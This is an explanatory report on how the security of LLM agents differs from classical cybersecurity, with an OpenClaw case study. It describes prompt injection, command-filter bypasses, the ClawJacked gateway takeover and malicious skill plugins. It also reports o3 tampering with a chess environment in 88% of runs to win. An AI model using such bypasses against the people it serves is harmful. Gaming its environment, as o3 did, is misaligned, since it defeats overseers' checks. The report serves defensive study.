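# Which Security Properties of AI Agents Differ in Kind from Classical Cybersecurity

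## How an LLM agent works, and what classical security assumes

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with software tools, and often with a memory, so that its text triggers actions such as searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and applies permissions.

Classical computer security is the set of principles and controls developed for shared computers, for programs whose code is fixed before they run. Some agent failures are clearly old problems, and others are old problems at a new speed or scale. Others come from combining steps that are each permitted, and some may have a structure that no classical control fits. Telling these apart requires knowing how an agent works and what each classical control assumes.

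### The agent loop

Suppose an assistant has three tools for handling its user's email: one searches the mailbox, one opens a message and one sends a message in the user's name. The user asks it to find out when a supplier wants to meet and to confirm the time.

The harness first builds the model's input, the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the developer's instructions, followed by the conversation, with the user's newest message at the end (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. The model generates further tokens from this sequence, and the software converts them back into text. That text is either an answer for the user or a tool call. Here it is a tool call, a short structured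 record that names the search tool and gives the supplier's name as the search term.

So far nothing has happened in the mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the record, runs the search with the user's credentials and appends the result to the sequence. Then it puts the whole sequence through the model again. This time the model produces a call to open the supplier's latest message. The harness opens it and appends the supplier's text to the sequence. On the next pass the model produces a call to the sending tool with the recipient and the text filled in, and the harness sends the mail. The loop ends when the model produces ordinary text for the user instead of another tool call.

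Codex resends the full conversation with every request to the model, so the input keeps growing, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Every model has a context window, the maximum length it can process in one pass. When a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. An email the assistant opened in the morning can therefore still be part of the input, whole or condensed, when the assistant writes to somebody else at noon.

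Labels in the sequence mark where each piece of text came from. In OpenAI's harmony format, on which it trained its open gpt-oss models, each message opens with a special token, number 200006 in the vocabulary, followed by a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, roles earlier in that list take priority, so the supplier's email, which arrives as tool output, ranks last. The labels are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, and the model learned in training how much weight to give each role.

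Permissions can be written as text in the prompt or enforced by code outside the model. Codex does both. It adds a message to the prompt that describes its sandbox, a confined environment with limits on files and network access, and explains when to ask the user for approval. The sandbox itself is code outside the model, and it covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools into agents, must enforce their own limits. Some tools run outside the developer's systems. Anthropic, for example, runs web search on its own servers, usually finishing before the developer's program receives any response. In the email assistant, a prompt that forbids mail to outsiders only influences what the model produces, whereas a check in the harness that refuses such mail runs whatever the model produces.

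### What there is to protect, and from whom

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and stopping an authorised person from using it. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assistant would violate confidentiality if it emailed a contract to a stranger, integrity if it sent an invoice in the user's name with the wrong bank account, and availability if it sent so many messages that the provider suspended the email account. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

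They also saw that security is hard to demonstrate because the requirement is negative. Proving that no unauthorised use can occur would require showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Engineers deal with this by first writing down a threat model, which states what needs protecting, which parts to trust and what the attacker can do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, already put this step first. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel worried that a user with a valid login would write a program to seize control of the operating system.

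*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model that much of the research on agents shares. The assets are the integrity of consequential actions, such as sending messages and making payments, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. The system prompt and what the user types are trusted, though the user may paste in something a stranger wrote. Web pages, files, emails, tool results and stored memory are untrusted. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows which defence is in place and can keep adjusting the attack, but cannot alter the model or the software that enforces the rules.

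For the assistant, this means that anyone who can email the user is a potential attacker and doesn't need a password. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction.

Threat models for agents differ on whether to trust the model. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user's own agent is benign and that the danger comes from outside services that feed it deceptive content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs. The security rules must then hold whether a forbidden action results from an attacker, an error or a goal the model should not have. A defender who trusts the model will mostly guard its inputs, while one who does not will guard its outputs.

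### The classical principles

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. The first is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. On Android, for example, an app cannot open files that belong to other apps, and its developer has to pick any further permissions from a list that the operating system offers. By the same rule, an email assistant that only writes summaries would have permission to read mail but not to send it.

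Least privilege assumes that someone knows in advance what a program needs to do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with phone apps in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An app generally has one purpose and performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can write a policy stating what the app may do and show it to the user at installation. Others can then inspect the code to see whether the app needs the permissions it requests. This approach assumes that the program is fixed in advance and that a developer writes the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about ordinary programs, called changes of authority while a system is running a severe complication.

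Complete mediation, the other principle, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. An online bank that follows it checks the customer's rights each time a browser requests a statement. If it checked only at login, a customer might open a neighbour's statement by changing the account number in the web address. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. For the assistant, complete mediation means that the system checks every outgoing message, even if the assistant also has a shell and could send mail from there.

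Such a check depends on knowing who is asking, so Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that designers must devise a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a study of personal agents like the assistant OpenClaw, likewise states that whenever an action crosses a boundary, the receiving side should be able to tell which trusted party asked for it. Complete mediation thus assumes that requests have identifiable senders and pass through some point where they can be checked.

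The reference monitor is the component that does the checking. For example, an operating system compares a user's rights with a file's permissions whenever a word processor tries to open the file. Anderson pictured the rules as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the allowed kinds of access in each cell. He required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely.

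Anderson then compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that check was off during most of the work the operating system did for the user. One could treat the operating system itself as the monitor, but with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The third requirement assumes that the checker is deterministic, because testing a monitor helps predict its future behaviour only if the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. Cryptography is the accepted exception, where a small chance of failure is tolerable because mathematicians can bound it.

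A monitor depends on other parts, such as the processor it runs on and the file that stores the policy. Together they make up the trusted computing base. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. On a laptop this includes the processor and the core of the operating system. A game is outside it, so a faulty game may crash without exposing another user's files. Security engineers try to keep the trusted base small because any flaw inside it can defeat the policy. The concept assumes that attackers cannot influence the parts inside the base and that those parts behave predictably. In the email assistant, the harness code that approves outgoing mail belongs in the trusted base, and the designer must decide whether the model does too.

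Several of these controls also assume a clear separation between code and data. Zhang and colleagues recall that the standard design of digital computers keeps programs and data in the same memory, and that engineers had to add the separation later, usually after attacks had shown the need for it. In a buffer overflow, the attacker supplies more data than a program has reserved room for, and the excess spills into memory that controls the program. In response, processors began enforcing a rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both. Attackers can still chain together pieces of code already in memory, but security engineers still regard the rule as foundational.

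Databases had a similar problem. If a web shop pastes a customer's search term directly into a database command, the customer can type in a command of their own, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries solved this. The shop sets the structure of the command first and fills in the search term afterwards, so the database can only read the term as a value. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the problem was solved by fixing the structure, never by recognising malicious input. The solution works because the database language has a formal grammar, which lets a program determine which part of a command is instruction and which part is content.

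Access control can grant or refuse a program permission to read data, but it doesn't restrict what the program does with the data afterwards. Information flow control does, by attaching labels to data, carrying the labels along as programs process the data, and restricting where labelled data may go. For example, a weather app needs the phone's location to pick a forecast. Information flow control could let the app read the location and still keep the exact coordinates from reaching an advertiser. Saltzer and Schroeder called this approach "putting strings on information" and pointed to an early system, ADEPT, which gave every output file the highest secrecy level among its inputs.

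Labels can record trustworthiness as well as secrecy. Under the Biba integrity model, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level and may no longer change anything at a higher level. An email assistant under this rule could open a stranger's message, but would then need fresh approval before sending anything in the user's name. Strict labelling would block much useful work, so such systems also need to let someone with authority release a particular secret or accept a particular untrusted input. All of this assumes that the system can follow labels through a computation, from the inputs to the outputs they affected.

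The confused deputy is a failure that can occur when one program acts for two parties. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

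No check had failed, even though the user had never had the right to touch that file. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, the compiler would hold another for its statistics, and a file name alone would not open anything. This works only if the programmer knows, when writing each instruction of the compiler, on whose behalf that instruction acts. The email assistant also combines two sources, since it has the user's right to send mail while it processes text that other people wrote.

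No single control is reliable enough, so engineers stack several, an approach called defence in depth. Zhang and colleagues describe it as varied and redundant layers, so that when an attacker gets past one, the others can still stop or detect the intrusion. In a web browser, for example, one rule determines which scripts a page may load, another keeps a script from reading other sites' data, and a third verifies that a script has not changed since the site's developer approved it. The operating system also limits which files the browser can write.

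Stacking layers helps only if the same trick does not defeat all of them at once. It also assumes stable boundaries where each layer has enough information to make its own kind of decision. The operating system, for example, tracks files but not cookies, which the browser manages. For the email assistant, the layers might be a cap on outgoing messages at the mail server, a check on recipients in the harness, and a window that asks the user to confirm. The third layer depends on a person, so it needs what Saltzer and Schroeder called psychological acceptability, meaning that protection must be easy enough for people to routinely apply it correctly. A user who does not understand the window, or has stopped reading it, may approve the wrong message.

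## Four classes, and a survey that sorted 274 papers

Every classical control depends on some assumption about the software it protects. We can therefore judge how new an agent failure is by identifying the classical control that would normally prevent it and checking whether an agent meets that control's assumption.

The answers sort failures into four working classes: unchanged, amplified, composed and newly structured. Other published schemes divide the field differently, and researchers have not agreed on a common set of labels.

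### Applying the test

In an unchanged failure, the flaw is old and the old control works as well as before. Suppose anyone can open the email assistant's web settings page without a password. The control is authentication, which assumes that the server can check who is connecting before it answers. A server that runs an agent can do this as easily as any other server, so adding a login fixes the flaw.

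An amplified failure also has an old mechanism and an old control, but agents have changed its speed, cost, scale or reach enough to strain the control. For example, a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so administrators race to install it before somebody writes an attack. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, cited in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), an agent exploited 87% of a set of published vulnerabilities for about $8.80 per exploit. A human expert would have cost an estimated 2.8 times as much. The patch stops an AI attacker as well as it stops a human one, but administrators have less time to install it.

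In a composed failure, every step is familiar and permitted, and the harm comes from the combination. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack by Jones and colleagues on an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent installed a web application, changed which program opens a certain type of file, and then clicked a downloaded file. Together these steps ran the attacker's code inside a hardened container, although a filter that checked one action at a time would have flagged none of them.

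Such a filter assumes that a series of harmless actions is harmless. Classical engineers knew of exceptions, and information flow control can catch some of them. With ordinary software, a developer can read the code and work out which sequences of actions it can produce, but an agent picks its next step while it runs.

A failure is newly structured if the agent does not meet the assumption behind the control, so the control cannot carry over unchanged. Parameterised queries, for example, depend on the database language having a formal grammar, and the text that the email assistant reads has no formal grammar.

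The class depends on which control is being considered, so a single incident can fall into more than one. Prompt injection defeats the separation of code and data, but not a check in the harness that refuses to send mail to strangers. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES build on this by enforcing rules outside the model. "Newly structured" therefore describes the failure of a particular control, and another control may still limit the damage. The line between "unchanged" and "amplified" is a matter of degree, because someone has to judge when a control is under strain.

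### What the survey counted

Shahriar and colleagues sorted attacks by novelty. They searched academic repositories for work on the security of LLM agents from January 2023 to May 2026, went through conference proceedings by hand and followed up references. They found 274 papers, of which 113 concern the use of agents for security work, 86 concern threats to agents and 123 concern defences, with some papers in more than one group. The novelty labels apply only to the 86 threat papers.

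Three of the authors coded the papers, one for each group. An author who had not coded a group then checked it, and where two labels differed, the third author decided. For novelty they used three labels:

- A threat is inherited if researchers have demonstrated it against a standalone model and it carries into the agent with no change in mechanism or effectiveness.
- It is amplified if the mechanism exists in the standalone model, but the paper reports that the attack succeeds more often, that the model refuses less often, or that attackers can reach more of the system once the model is part of an agent.
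- It is agent-native if the attack has no realisable form without memory, a tool interface, a channel between agents or a planning loop.

If a paper tested the same model both alone and inside an agent, the coders based the label on that comparison. If it tested only the agent, they labeled it "amplified" when the paper attributed the effect to a specific component of the agent and left it unclassified otherwise.

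The survey classified 50.5% of the attacks as agent-native and 41.4% as inherited or amplified, and could not classify the remaining 8.1%. These shares are 50, 41 and 8 of 99 labels. There are more labels than labeled papers because one paper can carry several.

The labels varied by type of attack. Of the 25 labels for jailbreaks, which try to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse, 20 were inherited or amplified. Prompt injection was mostly agent-native (23 of 36 labels) because the injected text often arrives in tool results, which a model without tools never reads. Other agent-native attacks poison an agent's memory, tamper with messages between agents, plant instructions in tool descriptions, or redirect a plan the agent has already made.

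The agent-native group also includes cases without an attacker. Bondarenko and colleagues told OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to beat a strong chess engine, and it tampered with the game environment in 88% of runs, although nobody had told it to cheat.

An experiment by Chiang and colleagues, described in the survey, illustrates amplification. They gave identical malicious instructions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and added the parts of an agent one at a time. On its own, the model refused every request. The rate of clear refusals fell to 93.3% when they put the user's goal into the system prompt, to 73.3% when the model also produced its actions step by step, and to 53.3% when it also received a running record of events. The model was the same throughout, so the drop must come from the software around it. Current models may give different numbers.

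Comparisons like this within a single paper are a strength of the coding, because attack success rates are hard to compare across papers. In WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, injected text diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases, but the attacker achieved their final goal in only 16.7%. Another paper could cite either figure as the attack success rate.

The counts also reflect what researchers choose to study. The user's query and the system prompt account for 56.8% of the attacks, which Shahriar and colleagues attribute to convenience, since such attacks can be tested without tools or memory. They found no attack aimed at the agent's review of its own output. Half of the published attacks are agent-native, but the proportion may differ for attacks on deployed agents.

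### An old attack can carry a new label

The survey compares agents with standalone language models, but finding what differs from classical cybersecurity requires comparing them with ordinary software. The two comparisons can give opposite answers.

A jailbreak prompt that works equally well on a chatbot and on an agent counts as inherited, but ordinary access control has no equivalent. An operating system enforces file permissions in code, so a user cannot gain access by arguing for it. A model learns to refuse during training, and the user's own text can weaken that refusal. Under the test above, the jailbreak is newly structured because the assumption that input cannot rewrite the rule fails.

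Conversely, the survey's rule would class some familiar flaws as agent-native. Liu and colleagues built an automated testing tool, AgentFuzz, and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents, including SQL injection and command injection. These attacks need the agent's tool interface, so they meet the survey's rule, but a security engineer would recognise the flaws at once. Where the developer can set the structure of the database command in advance, the old control still works, and the failure is the same even though a model supplies the malicious value.

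So the 50.5% includes some familiar flaws, and the 41.4% includes some that classical security has no ready solution for. The survey is good evidence that tools, memory and planning loops expose agents to many attacks that a chatbot does not face, but it was not designed to measure how many of these attacks are new to security as a whole.

### The dispute over novelty

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that agents face problems strikingly similar to those of operating systems. They compare the model to the user, an untrusted actor, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel, the core of the operating system that decides what programs may do. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to make requests of the kernel, and the model's context corresponds to working memory.

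The comparison with operating systems helps trace vague worries to specific design faults. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, much as if an operating system let every program share one area of memory. In all four, the code that controls access to files also ran with the same privileges as the code that processes input, whereas operating systems separate the two.

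Some parts of the comparison fit less well. Skills, the add-ons that teach an OpenClaw-style agent a new task, correspond to programs in the mapping. But Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill is generally a description the model reads, and the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. They conclude that established techniques can mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some capabilities of agents remain insecure by design.

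*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also relies on systems engineering but puts more emphasis on what is missing. Classical policies govern a static piece of code, but with an agent "there is no app developer and there is no app", so nobody can write the policy beforehand. Web browsers also run code they have not seen before, but they have protective components that agents lack. The paper rejects having another model write the policy or judge each action, because this would make the reference monitor and the trusted computing base probabilistic, with no guarantee that the policy grants only the permissions a task needs.

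Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, go further and call the challenges fundamentally different from those of traditional software. They reviewed 128 papers and give three main reasons. Agents combine programs with a model's reasoning, can choose their own sequence of actions, and retrieve memories by similarity of meaning, whereas older systems use predefined queries.

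Their own analysis makes the difference look more gradual. They rate agents on seven design dimensions, each running from least to most flexible, including how far the agent trusts outside data, who defines its workflow and which tools it can use. An email assistant whose developer fixed the steps in advance would be close to ordinary software, while one that can install new tools and plan freely would be far from it. Kim and colleagues also reviewed only risks that are unique to agents or much greater in them, so their review cannot show what share of an agent's problems is old.

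They do give examples that the older vocabulary fits poorly. Models sometimes invent names for software packages, and attackers can register malicious packages under the names that models often invent, then wait for a coding agent to install one. The model's ordinary mistake lets the attacker in, although the attacker never sent the agent anything.

Others would also change what counts as a breach. In March 2026, thirty experts from academia, industry and government met in Valencia to discuss the risks of agents. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report their view that breaches should include harmful behaviour, such as discriminatory outcomes, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as explicit security violations.

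These harms are real, but the wider definition is harder to enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a violation by lack of authority, which a monitor can check. A flattering answer exceeds nobody's authority, so it is unclear what rule a monitor could enforce against it. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they say that organisations must set explicit boundaries for the agent before they can measure deviations.

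### When the same action is a violation

Another group argues that security depends on the context of an action, and that most work on agents is focused on the wrong thing. Their example is the instruction to delete the file with ID 13. The deletion is routine if the file's owner gives the agent that instruction, but it is an attack if the agent reads the same words in a stranger's document. A filter that examines only the words has to block both or allow both.

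Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, set out four properties that must all hold at every step.

Source authorization means that the command comes from someone entitled to give it. A web page that claims to speak for an administrator does not qualify.

Task alignment means the agent's overall objective is authorized. A support agent asked to find out why one user cannot log in violates task alignment if it rewrites the password rules for other users.

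Action alignment means that each action serves the objective. A shopping agent that orders groceries within a budget and then adds an expensive blender still has the right objective, but adding the blender doesn't serve it.

Data isolation means that information stays within its permitted boundaries. If an agent learns a witness's sealed identity while helping one lawyer, it must not later mention it to a lawyer on a different case.

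They define the context at step *t* as

$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

where *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the record of actions and observations so far, *M* is the agent's memory and *E* is the state of the systems it acts on. *S* is the set of sources the system has currently authenticated, and *G* is a graph of permissions that shows which source may access or influence which other. An action is secure if and only if all four properties hold in that context. The deletion of file 13 can therefore be the same action in two contexts and be secure in only one of them.

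Siu, He and colleagues (2026) state in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that the four properties are "not new" and that each matches an authorization question from classical security. They regard prompt injection through outside content as an agent version of Hardy's confused deputy, because the agent uses its own authority to act on a request from a source that has none.

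The questions are harder to answer for an agent than in classical security. The framework relies on five "oracle functions", which specify the information a perfect checker would need. One identifies which inputs contained the instructions behind an action, another traces where those inputs came from, and three measure the objective at the level of the request, the record so far and the single action. It may be impossible to build these functions perfectly. An operating system can identify which user's process made a request, but in an agent any text in the context may have affected the next tool call, and a checker has to infer which text did. The classical principle still applies, but the assumption that every request has an identifiable sender fails.

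To support their case against judging actions by content, Siu and colleagues examined all 45 injection tasks in WASP and in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For each task, they could construct a situation in which a legitimate user would plausibly ask for the same thing. For example, a request to add an outsider as owner of a software project could come from an attacker or from a user bringing in a new technical lead.

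One author constructed all 45 situations, and some are more natural than others. They show that content alone cannot settle whether an action is authorized. Content can still be useful evidence, since some requests are far more common from attackers than from users, and a filter that catches these could serve as one layer among several.

The definitions are also still changing. In the framework paper, an injected command violates source authorization, and it violates action alignment because the action does not serve what the user wanted. In the ICML paper, the injected deletion violates task alignment but passes action alignment, because the action serves the objective the agent has by then adopted. Monitors built from the two papers could therefore record the same attack differently.

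### What respondents told the US government

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The request set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and concentrated on those that come from the model: hostile data, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that threaten security by their own behaviour, for instance by pursuing unintended goals. CAISI asked which threats to agents differ from those facing traditional software and whether some existing practices might not suit agents.

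More than 80 substantive comments arrived, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a round-up by the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. Respondents included Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, trade associations, and research groups such as Georgetown's CSET.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the comments in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, which NIST published as AI 800-5. Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adaptation. They saw a role for government in guidance on implementation, information-sharing and standards.

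The agreement on novel threats is weak evidence, because CAISI had asked about novel threats. The agreement on old principles is stronger evidence, because the questions invited respondents to name practices that do not fit. Many respondents also have a commercial interest in the answer. Okta, for example, sells identity management and asked for agents to become "first-class digital identities".

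The Technology Policy Institute found that respondents most often favored extending NIST's existing frameworks over building a separate one for agents. Respondents still treated agents as categorically different from both ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and long series of actions at machine speed. The two positions are compatible if the list of controls stays the same while the assumptions behind some of them no longer hold. Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, made a similar argument in its response, saying that agent architectures change core assumptions. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a published version of that response.

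Several of the specific proposals were classical. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recommended running agents in virtual machines instead of containers because containers share the host machine's kernel, a concern that applies to any untrusted program. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others asked for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that the model cannot fill that role because it can produce different outputs from the same inputs.

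Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the definitions of an incident in federal law and in NIST's own incident-handling guide do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The federal law, FISMA, defines an incident largely by the absence of lawful authority, but an agent that deletes the wrong database may have had every permission it used.

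## OpenClaw: ordinary software flaws in an agent

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. It can read and change files, run shell commands, control a web browser and send messages in its user's name. It first came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*). In February its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI and the project moved to a foundation. By then it had 200,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Fort in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Pirch and colleagues counted 366,000 in May.

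OpenClaw's gateway program runs continuously on the user's machine. It receives messages through adapters for 15 messaging platforms and passes them to the agent loop. Add-ons called skills come from a public marketplace, ClawHub. A separate process runs the agent's commands directly on the computer unless the user has set up a sandbox. A stranger who gains control of the gateway can therefore reach the user's files, accounts and shell.

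### What the advisories describe

When a project learns of a security flaw, it normally publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and names the version that fixes it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that OpenClaw published 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 published by 15 April. Of these, 121 concerned the gateway (seven of them critical), 119 the messaging adapters, and 77 the filter that decides which shell commands may run. Only 11 concerned the model's context, where prompt injection takes effect.

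That last figure probably understates the problem, because an advisory usually points to faulty code and a successful prompt injection may not involve any. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, observe that many AI security failures first appear as research write-ups or odd behaviour.

User reports show a similar pattern, but injection is more prominent. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) matched 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances. Faulty access control made up 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, injection of all kinds 16.7%, and unsafe execution, mostly of add-ons, 11.7%. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit each reported concern.

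Four types of flaw recur in these sources.

**Command execution.** OpenClaw compared the text of each shell command with a list of permitted commands, but the same command can be written in many ways. A shell joins lines that end in a backslash, a single program called busybox contains dozens of others, and GNU tools accept shortened option names, so a rule that blocks `--output` misses `--outp`. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a family of bypasses to the assumption that a command's text identifies what it will do. The standard fix is to start a known program directly, without a shell, and pass its arguments as separate values, as a parameterised query does. An agent that needs a full shell cannot work this way, so it needs a sandbox that limits what any command can reach.

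**Exposed interfaces.** One Reddit post in Akhond and colleagues' collection mentions more than 900 gateways that were open to the internet and leaking keys and chats. The standard fix is to accept connections only from the local machine and to require a private network for remote access.

**Missing authentication.** The gateway treated connections from the user's own machine as safe, but a web page in the user's browser can also open such a connection. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, explains how an attack called ClawJacked used this. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but that rule doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of two-way connection. The gateway also exempted local connections from its limit on repeated attempts, so a malicious page could keep guessing until it got in, then steal the login tokens and take over the agent.

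In *ASTELD*'s account of ClawJacked, the attacker doesn't need to influence the model, and ordinary web security measures stop the attack: authenticating every connection, checking which site opened it, and limiting failed attempts. Ristig and Hill instead describe ClawJacked as indirect prompt injection. OpenClaw released a patch on 26 February.

The messaging adapters had a related weakness. Each of the 15 did its own check of who was allowed to message the agent, and the recurring mistake was to identify senders by a field that can change, such as a username. Anyone who later obtains a permitted username then passes the check. Using a permanent account number fixes this. Flaws in this part of the software continued to appear. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), a threat database entry from 26 September, records a high-severity lack of authorization in the Slack component.

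**Plaintext credentials.** An agent needs passwords and access keys to act for its user, and users reported that OpenClaw kept them in ordinary text files. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) points out that an intruder can collect such credentials in bulk and then impersonate the user while leaving few traces. The standard fix is to encrypt stored credentials and use ones that carry few rights and expire soon. One Reddit user recommended giving the agent a GitHub token that can only propose code changes. Limiting rights in this way is especially useful for an agent, because encryption protects a key from a thief who copies the disk but not from an attacker who tricks the agent into using it.

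Fixes for these flaws exist, but they have not all reached users. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a secrets store that does not encrypt its contents on disk and a new sandbox that is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Many advisories also lack a CVE number, the public identifier that companies' patching tools use to find flaws. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a May blog post, counted 413 CVE records, well short of the number of advisories.

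In September the project reported on an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The maintainers had fixed all the actionable ones, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Several cases were failures of complete mediation, in which the software checked one resource and then acted on another, or a long-running task kept access that the owner had revoked.

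### Testing the comparison with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues, who compare agents with operating systems, tested whether the missing protections matter in practice. They chose OpenClaw and three alternatives: IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the team restored to a clean state before every test. They used kernel-level monitoring to check whether each attack succeeded. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply a skill, but had no direct access to the computer.

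OpenClaw failed all 16 tests, NemoClaw failed 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot failed seven each. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw because it lacked the features they targeted. In all four agents, one user could extract another user's conversations, and an attacker could make the agent message people it had no reason to contact. The researchers mostly used default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, so the results show which attacks can work but not how often they do. Most of the attacks on IronClaw also worked when the researchers swapped in other models.

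The test also showed that established protections work when developers apply them fully. IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all prevented attackers from changing the agent's own code and stealing stored credentials. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, prevented neither. Small gaps undid some of the protection, and attackers could still change IronClaw's configuration.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* makes a similar comparison and identifies five classical principles that current designs break. Its benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 attack tasks. The testers planted fake credentials with unique markers and searched for them in nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages and logs. For other attacks, they checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart or changed the agent's decision. They ran five models on OpenClaw,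 NemoClaw and a hardened variant, SeClaw. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged across the five models.

| Principle | How the agents break it | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation and least privilege | Skills share one context with the user's request and receive all the agent's permissions | 68.0% | 24.8% |
| Protection of stored state | Nothing verifies memory, settings or logs | 55.7% | 45.3% |
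| Checks on outgoing data | All outgoing calls use one set of credentials | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Separation of data and instructions | Text in a document has the same authority as the user's request | 53.6% | 45.0% |

The largest improvement came from removing support for the plugins that some skills include. A plugin is program code that runs inside the gateway and never passes through the model. Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, and in none on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. SeClaw's users therefore lose the harmless ones too.

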